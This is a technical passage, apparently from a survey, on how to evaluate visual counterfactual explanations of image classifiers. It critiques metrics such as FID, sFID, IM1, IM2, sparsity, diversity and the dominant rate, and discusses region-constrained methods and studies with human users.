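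A model trained from scratch on the same biased data will probably learn the watermark if that is the easier feature, and then it will accept the image. With another random start or architecture, it may rely more on the mouth and reject the image. Väth and colleagues' oracles are models of this kind, since all of them were trained on ImageNet. If one of them accepts an image, the object may really have changed, or the oracle and the classifier may share a shortcut.

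If 100 counterfactuals all expose the watermark, NA should be close to 100%, while agreement with an expert would be 0%. Both numbers would be correct, but ranking methods by the expert's agreement would favor those that avoid changing shortcuts. One such method, by Qiao and colleagues, trains a separate model to distinguish the features that define the class from those that merely accompany it, and penalizes changes to the latter. They acknowledge that the explained classifier may rely on such features, but argue that changing them seldom gives a useful explanation. For the watermark classifier, their penalty would push the search away from the only feature that explains its decisions.

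It is therefore best to record the results separately for each image. In the table, a "copy" is a model distilled from $f$. An "expert" is either a person or a model trained on unbiased data, used to determine from the counterfactual alone whether it belongs to the target class.

| $f$ flips | Copy flips | Expert agrees | Most likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | true counterfactual | check that the visible change caused the flip |
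| yes | yes | no | shortcut, or an adversarial pattern that transfers | look for a visible change that recurs in other images |
| yes | no | yes | real change of class, but close to the boundary of $f$, or a poor copy | search for a larger margin and test with more copies |
| yes | no | no | adversarial example, or a shortcut that the copy did not inherit | test with a copy distilled on more varied images |
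| no | yes | yes | failed attempt just short of the boundary, or an error of $f$ that the copy lacks | continue the search |
| no | yes | no | the image exploits the copy alone | discard it |
| no | no | yes | $f$ may ignore the feature that defines the class | test $f$ on real images that separate this feature from likely shortcuts |
| no | no | no | the change is too small or irrelevant | increase the step size or the number of steps |

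## Testing whether the image stays on the data manifold

We can compute how far an image lies from the manifold only for toy datasets like the squares. The published tests all use a stand-in for this distance, such as the statistics of a whole set of images or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing a single image. Every stand-in gives good scores to some images that are far from the manifold, and those images differ from test to test.

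### Fréchet Inception Distance

The features that FID compares are the outputs of one of the last layers of a trained network, usually Inception V3. The real images have average features $\mu_1$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$, and the counterfactuals have $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$. Then

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

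FID therefore describes a set of images and has no meaning for one image. Suppose the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among real photographs. In one set of counterfactuals, 98% match the real photographs and 2% are ruined, with a feature value of 5. The FID is about 0.055. In another set, every image is slightly too soft, which shifts the feature by 0.25, and the FID is about 0.063. The set with the ruined images gets the better score, so a low FID does not guarantee that any one person's explanation is usable.

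FID also doesn't measure whether each counterfactual matches its factual. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) points out that a generator could score well by disregarding its input and producing any realistic picture. FID also requires many images. Hvilshøj and colleagues use 256 features, whose covariance matrix has 32,896 separate entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred images. Jeanneret and colleagues compute FID only for the images that flipped the classifier, and they warn that the values are not comparable between methods with very different flip rates.

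### Split FID

The FID between two random samples of real photographs is above zero because their averages and spreads differ a little by chance. Counterfactuals made from the reference photographs share that sample's peculiarities, so these chance differences cancel. A method that returned every factual unchanged would therefore get an FID of zero.

Split FID (sFID), the comparison between halves that narrowed ACE's lead over DiME, removes this advantage. It averages over $R$ random divisions of the factuals into halves $A_r$ and $B_r$:

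$$\text{sFID}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\text{FID}(A_r,B'_r)+\text{FID}(B_r,A'_r)}{2}$$

Here $A'_r$ and $B'_r$ are the counterfactuals made from $A_r$ and $B_r$. Qiao and colleagues use ten divisions.

The difference is large for methods that paste back original pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE with and without its final restoration on the smile task of CelebA-HQ. The restoration lowered FID by 88%, from 26.1 to 3.2, but sFID by only 45%, from 36.8 to 20.2. Some of this improvement is real, because the restoration also undoes damage from ACE's filter.

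Even the ranking of two methods can depend on whether FID or sFID is used. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, Qiao and colleagues find that ACE has a better FID than DiME (5.9 against 15.8) but a worse sFID (38.2 against 26.8). In Jeanneret and colleagues' own measurements, ACE is better on both. ACE's flip rate was 77.5% in Qiao and colleagues' comparison and 95% in Jeanneret and colleagues', so the number of images may explain part of the disagreement.

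Luu and colleagues note that sFID also varies with how one divides the images. Readers also need to check what a paper means by sFID, because Oueslati and colleagues describe theirs as a comparison of local windows within the images.

Splitting does not help detect invisible noise, because photographs with an adversarial pattern have nearly the same statistics as untouched ones, so their sFID will be close to that of the untouched images. Computing the sFID of the untouched images gives a useful reference, since an sFID of 20 is excellent if real photographs get 19 but mediocre if they get 8.

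### Comparing autoencoder reconstructions

An autoencoder trained on one kind of image rebuilds that kind well and others badly. Van Looveren and Klaise based two scores on this. For a counterfactual $x'$ that should move from class $p$ to class $q$, the first is

$$\text{IM1}(x')=\frac{\|x'-AE_q(x')\|^2}{\|x'-AE_p(x')\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $AE_p$ and $AE_q$ are autoencoders trained on images of one class each, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means that $x'$ resembles the new class more than the old one. According to Bender and colleagues, this is the main realism score in the evaluation of Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals.

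The second score compares the reconstruction by $AE_q$ with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes:

$$\text{IM2}(x')=\frac{\|AE_q(x')-AE(x')\|^2}{\|x'\|_1+\epsilon}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute pixel values. If the two reconstructions agree, $x'$ is supposed to fit both the target class and the dataset as a whole.

IM1 becomes uninformative if the classes look alike. Suppose each autoencoder has an error of 100 on a face because it misses fine detail, and using the autoencoder for the wrong class adds only 2. IM1 then ranges from $100/102\approx0.98$ for a perfect counterfactual to $102/100=1.02$ for a complete failure. Hvilshøj and colleagues also found that one target class can be easier to reconstruct than another. In their example, a handwritten 1 changed into a 7 looks about as realistic as the 1 changed into a 0, but the IM1 of the 7 is twice as good.

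An image can get a good IM2 score because it contains almost nothing. An almost black picture scored better than a recognizable 8 because it contained little that the autoencoders could reconstruct differently. The score also depends on the range of the pixel values. A black pixel adds nothing to the denominator if values run from 0 to 1, but adds 0.5 if they run from −0.5 to 0.5, which matters a lot for digits on a black background. One set of counterfactuals had an IM2 (multiplied by 100) of 1.47 with the first range and 0.17 with the second. A much poorer set had 0.53 with the second range, so a reader who compared 1.47 from one publication with 0.53 from another would choose the wrong method.

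### Likelihood and reconstruction error for one image

A normalizing flow gives every image a probability density. If $z$ is the code of $x'$ and $J$ the Jacobian of the generator, then

$$\log p(x')=\log p_Z(z)-\log|\det J|$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the codes, usually a standard normal distribution. Unlike FID, this applies to a single image. But it measures closeness to the flow's version of the manifold. In the earlier two-number example, the flow that shrinks the unnatural direction $b$ by a factor of 0.1 let the search end at $a\approx0.7$ and $b\approx0.17$. The code of that point is $(0.7,\,1.7)$. Both numbers are ordinary for a standard normal distribution, so the likelihood gives no warning, although no natural image has a $b$ other than zero. A generator that let a pattern through during the search will usually accept it in the test as well, so the test needs a generator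 that the search did not use.

Very high likelihoods are also suspicious. The density of a code with 49,152 numbers is highest when all of them are zero, but the codes of typical images lie about $\sqrt{49{,}152}\approx222$ away from that point. If we ignore the determinant, a bland image whose code is near zero therefore has a higher likelihood than a typical photograph.

Diffusion models don't give a likelihood so directly. A common substitute is to add noise to $x'$ and measure how well the network predicts it:

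$$r(x')=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\bigl\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

With an autoencoder, the score is the reconstruction error $\|x'-AE(x')\|^2$ instead. Smooth or empty images again get low errors because they are easy to reconstruct, and so do adversarial patterns if the autoencoder is good enough to encode them. In either case, the raw number means little until it is ranked against the scores of photographs that the generator did not see in training, for example "worse than 97% of them".

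### Inspection by experts

A pathologist can spot a nucleus that a cell could not have, which none of the scores above would reveal. To test whether a counterfactual looks real, rather than whether it shows the intended class, one can show experts the counterfactual beside an unrelated real image and ask which is real. If they are right half the time, they can't tell the two apart. With 100 pairs, the uncertainty in that rate is about ten percentage points either way.

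Experts miss faint patterns and may reject an image for reasons that don't matter to the classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues left human studies out of their comparison because such studies are usually specific to one field.

### Which scores failed in a direct comparison

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared the scores for three methods on three datasets to see whether they agreed with what people could see. The first method, following Wachter and colleagues, was gradient descent on the pixels. The second, by Van Looveren and Klaise, uses an autoencoder to pull the search towards a typical example of the target class. The third was Hvilshøj and colleagues' own conditional invertible network, which both classifies images and generates them. It explained its own decisions, while the other two methods explained an ordinary network, so differences in the scores could come from either the methods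 or the classifiers. By eye, only the invertible network made realistic changes.

The simplest dataset, FakeMNIST, also has a correct answer. The researchers gave handwritten digits random labels and encoded each label in ten pixels at the top left, so a good counterfactual changes those pixels and leaves the digit alone. The invertible network did almost exactly this, and it ranked first on every score. Its FID was 0.12, against 252.5 for gradient descent and 310 for the prototype method. This agreement is weaker evidence for the scores than it seems, because the correct change is also very small, so a score that merely rewards small changes would give the same result.

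On ordinary MNIST digits and on CelebA-HQ faces, where the task was to add or remove makeup, a realistic change is larger.

| Score (better if) | MNIST: gradient descent | MNIST: prototype | MNIST: invertible network | Faces: gradient descent | Faces: prototype | Faces: invertible network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (lower) | 16 | 43 | 99 | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 (lower) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
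| IM2 × 100 (lower) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID (lower) | 50 | 308 | 91 | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Oracle score (higher) | 73% | 38% | 93% | 83% | 33% | 90% |

On the digits, FID was better for gradient descent than for the invertible network, although the target digit was hard to recognize in the gradient descent images. On the faces, FID ranked the methods correctly, while IM1 and IM2 hardly distinguished them and, if anything, ranked them in reverse. Pixel distance ranked the methods incorrectly on both datasets.

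Tiny changes scored well on each metric for a different reason. Pixel distance is by definition small when the change is small. The reference set for FID consisted of the factuals themselves, so images that had barely changed were bound to match it. With IM1, a tiny change adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, even if the autoencoder fails to reproduce it.

The success of FID on faces may not carry over to other evaluations. Because the images were only 64 by 64 pixels, Hvilshøj and colleagues replaced Inception's features with those from the last hidden layer of a network identical to the classifier being explained. If the trained weights were also identical, any change that flips the classifier's decision must also change these features, though it might not have changed Inception's.

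Their remedy is to ask other classifiers. The oracle score is the share of flipped images on which a separately trained classifier agrees with the explained one. The *Label Variation Score* (LVS), which the introduction to their paper once calls the Latent Variable Score, needs a dataset with several labels per image. For each label $l$ one trains a classifier $o_l$ and measures how much its output changes between factual and counterfactual:

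$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} d_{\text{JS}}\bigl[o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(x')\bigr]$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_{\text{JS}}$ is zero if the two outputs are equal. Changing a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.53 bits, while changing it from 0.1 to 0.2 gives only 0.014 bits, so slight disturbances add little to the divergence.

On FakeMNIST, the LVS for the digit was zero with the invertible network and high with the other two methods, which had altered the digit unnecessarily. On the faces, the invertible network strongly affected makeup and the related labels "lipstick" and "attractive", but had little effect on "smiling" and "high cheekbones". The prototype method affected all of these labels less, as expected when only the explained classifier responds to the changes.

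A crude smudge can also change a makeup classifier's output, so LVS is not really a manifold test. It also can't detect a change that the dataset has no label for, such as a copyright tag. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting it with FID, which makes sense because invisible noise that FID misses should leave LVS low. However, the evidence comes from only three methods, and the one they judged best by eye was their own.

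### What evaluations use now

Qiao and colleagues (2025), Luu and colleagues (2025) and Oueslati and colleagues (2026) don't list IM1, IM2 or LVS among their measures. The first two report FID and sFID, and comparing these scores can show when FID overstates a method's lead. In Luu and colleagues' tests on cheetahs and cougars, DVCE, which alters the whole picture, had an FID of 122 and an sFID of 132. Their own method, which edits only a region chosen from a heatmap, had an FID of 47 and an sFID of 77. Its lead was therefore 75 points on FID but 55 on sFID.

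Oueslati and colleagues add a failure rate, the share of counterfactuals in which an ordinary face detector no longer finds a face. It was 2.4% for their method and 3.8% for a latent-space version of DVCE. The failure rate catches ruined images that an average can hide, but it misses faces with only one bad feature. They found glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin in the DVCE images, yet the two methods had almost the same sFID (11.7 and 11.4).

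Qiao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to grade counterfactuals from 1 to 10 for validity, sparsity, proximity and realism. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the average grade was 8.55 for their method, 8.19 for ACE and 6.18 for DiME. An average of four grades doesn't show which images are realistic. For sparsity, they also told GPT-4o to consider whether the changed regions were causally relevant, so a picture that exposed a shortcut would lose marks for it.

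### When a realistic image misleads

A counterfactual can pass every realism test and still give the wrong impression of the classifier, because generators make extra changes. Luu and colleagues warn that if a diffusion model changes the hair while it changes the mouth, viewers will think that the classifier uses hair.

Such an addition can be hard to tell from a discovery. When ACE made women look "old", some of them acquired dark patches on the chin. Qiao and colleagues call these patches artefacts of the correlation between beards and age among men. But the explained classifier was trained on faces with the same correlation and may well respond to the patches. In their test on smiles, the flip rate fell steadily as they increased the penalty on changes to features that are only correlated with the class. They conclude that shortcuts had caused many of the earlier flips. If so, at least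 some changes of this kind belong in the explanation.

A generator can also remove features that should stay in the image. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a faint hospital marker, and the generator learned from X-rays without markers. Every pass through the generator erases the marker. The classifier's decision may then flip during the search only because the marker is gone, while the viewer attributes the change to a slightly clearer lung.

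The worst case is a shortcut that only a rare kind of image can expose. For the classifier that uses beards to decide who is blond, that image is a blond man with a beard, which CelebA rarely contains. A generator guided by a classifier draws images with probability

$$p(x'\mid y')\propto p(x')\,p(y'\mid x')$$

where $p(x')$ reflects how common such images were in training and $p(y'\mid x')$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. Take two candidates equally close to the factual, one with dark hair and one with blond hair and a beard. Let the first kind make up 30% of the training images and the second 0.1%, and let the classifier give them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9 for "not blond". The products are 0.297 and 0.0009, so the generator will produce the dark-haired version about 330 times as often. The user sees a classifier that has apparently learned hair colour.

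Oueslati and colleagues measured something similar, using a diffusion model with built-in named attributes that the user can switch on and off. They tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The classifier detected a beard in 1.3% of the images, compared with 75% for the DVCE variant, which added beards that looked fake. They consider the low figure a strength because their method stayed on the data manifold. But it also means that the method can't help someone check how a classifier treats bearded women.

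Realism scores add to the problem. A set of flawless photographs of bearded blond men would get a poor FID against CelebA because CelebA contains few such men. A generator trained on few images of such men will also reconstruct even real photographs of them badly.

### Realism or faithfulness

Bender and colleagues distinguish image editing, where a good picture is the goal, from explanation, where it is only a means. They value a poor picture that clearly and correctly shows which features the classifier used over a good one that doesn't. They draw on Swartout and Moore's remark that a misleading explanation is worse than none. SCE still uses a diffusion model in its search, so their position is not an argument for abandoning the data manifold.

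Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, go further and object to the separate generator. They trained a simple network on MNIST to over 90% accuracy and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. One result was almost identical to the 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, found by searching the latent space of a VAE, looked rather like a 7. The network classified all three as 7s with high confidence, so its outputs can't show which image explains it best. The third image looks like a 7 partly because of the VAE.

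They call a counterfactual *plausible* if it could have come from the real images of the target class, and *faithful* if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for that class. To sample from the latter, they start with a random image and repeatedly raise the classifier's raw score for the class while adding noise:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla E(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon_j r_j$$

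The energy $E$ is minus the raw score for the target class $y'$, $r_j$ is random noise, and $\epsilon_j$ is the step size. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance to many such samples, and its implausibility is its average distance to real training images of the target class.

Their method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual with low energy. It also penalizes images for which the classifier can't rule out the other classes. It determines this with *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to work out which labels are still reasonable for an input. ECCCo uses no generator, so the counterfactual looks realistic only if the classifier has learned what the class looks like, and an unrealistic one is evidence against the classifier.

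The idea is attractive, but a classifier's decisions don't determine its energy. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to the raw scores of all classes leaves every predicted probability unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{s_k(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)+h(x)}}=\frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

However, the energy of every image changes by $-h(x)$. Two classifiers that agree on every image can therefore have quite different "faithful" counterfactuals, and ordinary training doesn't favor one over the other. The average distances also have a weakness, because the point closest on average to a collection of faces is something like a blurred mean face.

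Others treat realism as a requirement. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that a method may make only realistic changes, because people can't see adversarial noise and so can't examine it for spurious correlations. Oueslati and colleagues add that adversarial images exploit weaknesses of the model and don't show which features would have to change. Qiao and colleagues worry that artefacts make explanations less useful in practice.

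The argument from invisible noise justifies requiring visible changes, but not realistic ones. A grey patch over a watermark is unrealistic, yet it is visible and easy to understand. A better reason to require realism is that classifiers are unreliable far from their training data, so an image may flip the decision because it looks odd. One can test for this in individual cases. For example, Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that ACE tends to blur the regions it changes. If the mouth in a counterfactual is blurred, one can blur the mouth in the original image to the same degree without changing the expression. If the decision stays the same, blur alone did not cause the flip, and the counterfactual is usable even if it looks poor.

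Bender and colleagues therefore seem to be right when the goal is to find faults in a classifier, provided that the user makes such checks. But someone who wants to know what to change to get a different decision needs a realistic counterfactual, one that could exist.

### A procedure for one image and for a set

For one image:

1. Pass the factual through the generator without any guidance and classify the result. If the score moves a long way, the generator may have caused the flip by repairing something.
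2. Compute the reconstruction error of the counterfactual with a generator that the search did not use, and rank it among a few hundred unseen photographs. Treat an image as suspect if it is worse than 95% of them, or if its error is unusually low.
3. If the image shows a rare combination, such as a blond man with a beard, rank real photographs of that combination too. If they do equally badly, the fault lies with the generator.
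4. Enlarge the difference between factual and counterfactual, and look for blur, seams and faint patterns. Ask an expert if the subject is specialized.
5. Put any defect into the factual without the intended change. Discard the counterfactual if the defect alone flips the decision.

For a set:

1. Compare methods only on factuals that all of them flipped, and report the flip rates separately, because this selection favours easy images.
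2. Compute sFID with the same ten divisions for every method and for the untouched photographs. Add plain FID only to show the gap.
3. Rank the individual reconstruction errors and look at the worst twentieth, which FID can hide. Break the errors down by subgroup where labels exist.
4. Show experts a random sample in pairs with real images.
5. Report the non-adversarial rate or LVS beside the realism scores, since invisible noise can pass all of the steps above.

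## Testing whether the change shows what the classifier relies on

A counterfactual can robustly flip the classifier's prediction and score well on realism, but still leave the viewer unable to name the feature that caused the flip. Most measures address this problem indirectly, by measuring how little the image changed or how few features changed. The dominant rate compares the change with what the classifier uses, but this requires knowing beforehand what the classifier uses. Other options are to restrict the change to a region chosen in advance or to ask people what they learned from the images.

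### Measures of closeness

*Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS) reduces the mismatch between pixel distances and human perception by comparing the layers of a trained network instead of pixels:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\bigl\|w_l\odot\bigl(\phi_l(x)_p-\phi_l(x')_p\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_p$ is the normalized list of features that layer $l$ computes at position $p$, and $N_l$ is the number of positions. The weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a third.

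SimSiam similarity, written $S^3$, compares whole images. Luu and colleagues define it as the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the factual and the counterfactual, so 1 is the best value. The features come from SimSiam, a network trained without labels to match differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. $S^3$ therefore probably changes little when the overall colour changes, even if the classifier relies on colour.

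For faces, the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is easier to interpret. A second network predicts the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA for both images, and MNAC is the average number of predictions that differ. If a smile disappears, the predictions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" may all change, so one visible change may count as three. Because the cutoff is 0.5, a probability that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a change, but one that rises from 0.51 to 0.99 doesn't.

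Tiny changes score well on all of these measures, so closeness scores can only be compared between methods that flip about the same number of images. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on images of zebras and sorrel horses. ACE with absolute differences had the highest $S^3$, 0.92, but the lowest flip rate, 47%.

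### Why the smallest change can be unreadable

Bender and colleagues' objection that the smallest change can be a faint mixture of features follows from the arithmetic of squared distance. Suppose that changing feature $i$ by $u_i$ lowers the score by $w_i u_i$, and that the score starts at $f_0$. The change with the smallest sum of squares that brings the score to zero is

$$u_i=\frac{f_0\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

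Every feature with a nonzero weight therefore changes. Suppose a smiling face has a score of 0.5. The mouth has a weight of 1, and 100 minor features, such as skin tone and the shadow under the chin, have a weight of 0.2 each. The squared weights add up to 5, so the mouth changes by 0.1 and every minor feature by 0.02. This change has a length of 0.22, compared with 0.5 if only the mouth changed.

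The mixture describes the classifier accurately, since each feature changes in proportion to its weight. But the minor features produce four fifths of the effect, and a change of 0.02 in any of them is too small to see, so a viewer would notice at most a slightly weaker smile.

The sum of absolute differences favours the mouth here because it is 0.5 for the mouth and 2.1 for the mixture. This only works if we measure the distance in features. If we measure it in pixels, the sum favours whichever feature covers the fewest pixels, such as the small square in the Square dataset.

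### Sparsity and diversity

Bender and colleagues therefore measure the change in features. An encoder $e$ turns each image into a list of feature values, and $\Delta=e(x)-e(x')$ is the list of changes. Their sparsity score is

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

where the average leaves out the largest change. For changes of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average of the others is 0.1, so sparsity is $1-0.1/0.9\approx0.89$. Including the largest change in the average would give 0.67.

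A useful reference value is 0.5, the average score if all the changes were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other changes would then average half the size of the largest, however many features there are. High scores are easy to get when there are many features. With 40 features, fully changing two and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.97, although a viewer still would not know which of the two mattered.

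Sparsity also ignores the size of the change, so changes of 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 0.89 as well. The score covers only the images that flipped, so a version of SCE without its surrogate could score 100% while flipping only 2% of the images.

To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues make two counterfactuals of the same factual and compare the directions of their changes:

$$\text{Diversity}=1-\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|}$$

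Two counterfactuals that darken the background by different amounts have a diversity of 0 because they change the image in the same direction. In the worked case on the Square dataset, the first search changed the background, and SCE's lock then forced the second to change the square. These changes are at right angles, so their diversity is 1. Changes in opposite directions would have a diversity of 2.

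The diversity score can be too low for a pair of face counterfactuals. If one removes a smile and adds makeup, and the other removes the smile and adds a beard, the changes in smile, makeup and beard might be $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. The diversity is 0.5 because both change the smile.

The reverse error is worse, because two images that hardly differ from the factual can have a diversity close to 1. In that case $\Delta$ is mostly the encoder's random error, and two random directions in the space of 40 features are nearly at right angles. Before relying on a high diversity, one should check that both changes are visible and that both images also flip the prediction of a distilled copy of the classifier.

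### The dominant rate

A change can be sparse and still affect the wrong feature. For datasets with two known competing features, Bender and colleagues check this with the *dominant rate*:

$$\text{DR}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is the share of images for which the dominant feature influences the decision more than its competitor, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of counterfactuals that change the dominant feature. Suppose the background dominates in 80 of 100 images. If 72 of the 100 counterfactuals change the background, DR is 90%. If 88 do, DR is 110%.

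A value above 100% therefore means that the method changes the dominant feature more often than that feature dominates. SCE's 103.9% on the Square dataset would result if every counterfactual changed the background and the background dominated in about 96% of the images. An accurate method would score 100%, although Bender and colleagues count higher values as better.

DR compares two totals, so errors can cancel out. If the background dominates in 50 images and the method changes it only in the other 50, DR is 100% even though every explanation is wrong. Counting the images in which the changed feature is the dominant one would avoid this.

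### When the feature encoder is wrong

The Square dataset includes the true feature values. For CelebA, Bender and colleagues have to use the raw scores of a network trained on the 40 attributes instead. For tissue images, they use the two raw scores, for malignancy and hospital, of a model trained on unbiased data. Errors in these scores lead to errors in the measure.

Like the Label Variation Score, the encoder misses any feature without a label. If a counterfactual only fades a copyright tag, $\Delta$ is mostly noise and its sparsity is uninformative. An encoder trained on the biased photographs can also learn the same shortcut as the classifier and encode a faded tag as the loss of a smile.

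Raw scores are also a problem because their scale is arbitrary. Suppose the score for "bald" rises from −10 to −5 and the score for "smiling" rises from −1.5 to 1.5. The changes are 5 and 3, so sparsity is 0.4 and baldness appears to be the main change. But the corresponding probabilities rise from almost 0 to 0.7% for "bald" and from 18% to 82% for "smiling". Computed from these, sparsity is 0.99 and smiling is the main change.

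One can test an encoder by changing one known feature at a time, for example by pasting a tag into ordinary photographs, and checking that only the value for that feature changes.

People can also replace the encoder. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists used a checklist to mark which tissue features they saw in the original and in the counterfactual. This ensures that an expert can see and name the features, but a shortcut that isn't on the list will go unrecorded. The pathologists also saw both images in one sequence, which introduces bias.

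### Confining the change to one region

If a counterfactual changes several things at once, we can't tell which of them flipped the decision, even with a perfect encoder. Sobieski and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The method changed the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption.

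They instead choose a region before the search and leave everything outside it untouched:

$$(1-R)\odot x'=(1-R)\odot x$$

The mask $R$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. ACE and SCE also restore parts of the factual, but they choose those parts based on the changes the search has made. Fixing the region in advance lets a user ask a specific question, such as whether changing the head alone is enough.

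Sobieski and colleagues' method, RCSB, uses an Image-to-Image Schrödinger Bridge as its generator, a model related to diffusion models and trained to fill holes in images. It starts from the damaged image instead of pure noise, so the classifier always has the intact surroundings as context. As in FastDiME, the classifier evaluates a one-step estimate of the clean image. The search also starts from a partly corrupted version of the original region, which preserves some of its structure.

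The user can draw the region by hand or take an object's outline from a segmentation model. RCSB can also derive the region from a heatmap by dividing the image into square cells, adding up the heatmap values in each, and keeping the cells with the highest totals.

The tests used the three ImageNet pairs from the earlier comparisons. These are the flip rates in percent:

| Region that may change | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
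|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of the image by heatmap | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Top 20% by heatmap | 97.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| The animal's exact outline | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Random shapes, 10–20% of the image | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Random shapes, 20–30% of the image | 92.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

For zebras and horses, the smallest heatmap regions gave an FID of 8.0, compared with 33.1 for DVCE, the best earlier method. Part of this improvement is automatic because 90% of the pixels are copied from the factual image. COUT was 0.74, while every earlier method scored below zero, so the classifier's decision changed after a small part of the edit was applied.

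Sobieski and colleagues present the results for random shapes as evidence that the method is versatile. But if changing almost any region can flip the decision, a flip doesn't show that the original decision depended on the region that was changed.

Suppose a classifier compares scores for "cat" and "tiger", and each of ten regions of a cat photograph adds 0.5 to the cat's lead, for a total of 5. Tiger colouring in any one region would change that region's contribution to −6 and the lead to −1.5, which flips the decision. Covering up the region would only reduce the lead to 4.5. Sobieski and colleagues found something like this in a real classifier, where tiger colouring on either the paws or the snout of a cat was enough to flip the decision. This shows that the classifier responds to tiger colouring in both places, but not why it originally classified the photograph as a cat.

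The altered region did cause the flip, because nothing else changed. The constraint also prevents some side effects of the generator, such as badly redrawn hands around an animal. But features that share the same pixels, like the colour and texture of the feathers, can still change together. The region could also contain an adversarial pattern, and none of the five measures in the main comparison tests the flip on another classifier.

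As a control, one can repeat the search in other regions of the same size and compare how large a change each needs to alter the prediction. For the classifier that relies on a watermark, a faint change to the watermark should alter the prediction, but even a large change to the mouth usually should not.

The choice of region can also hide a shortcut. Qiao and colleagues argue that changing the shape of a traffic sign is much less informative than changing its content. But someone who allows changes only to the content won't find out whether the classifier uses the shape.

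### What people learn from counterfactuals

*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami et al., 2021) tested counterfactuals on 12 radiology residents. They looked at six chest X-rays that a classifier had assessed for an enlarged heart. For each X-ray, the residents first saw only the classifier's decision, and then three explanations in random order. One was a heatmap. Another came from CycleGAN, a generator that translates between normal and abnormal X-rays without using the classifier. The third was the paper's own method, a video in which the X-ray gradually changes until the classifier's decision flips.

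The residents rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.14 without an explanation, 3.31 with the heatmap, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the counterfactual video. Only the video scored significantly higher than no explanation, and it did not differ significantly from the other two explanations.

The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.018 suggests. The test treated all 288 ratings as independent, although each resident gave 24 of them. The condition without an explanation also always came first. The results on helpfulness are inconsistent, since the video was the most helpful explanation in 57% of responses according to the text, but its average in the table is 0.24. Most importantly, the residents rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. In 23 responses to the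 decision shown without an explanation, they said they understood it because it was correct or because they assumed the classifier reasoned as they did.

The study does allow a comparison between metrics and ratings. CycleGAN had the better FID, and the residents also rated its images higher than the video for visual quality (4.55 against 4.24) and for resembling the same patient (4.51 against 4.14). But it flipped only 43% of the decisions about enlarged hearts, against 91% for the video, and the residents often saw no change in its images. The video was rated higher for understanding, so the flip rate agreed with that rating better than realism or closeness did. With only two methods, this could be a coincidence, though the residents' comments make the reason fairly clear.

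In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify the features a classifier used. They made pictures of two invented animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also correlated with the class, but the background did not. The researchers could change each attribute separately, so they could measure its influence on the classifier.

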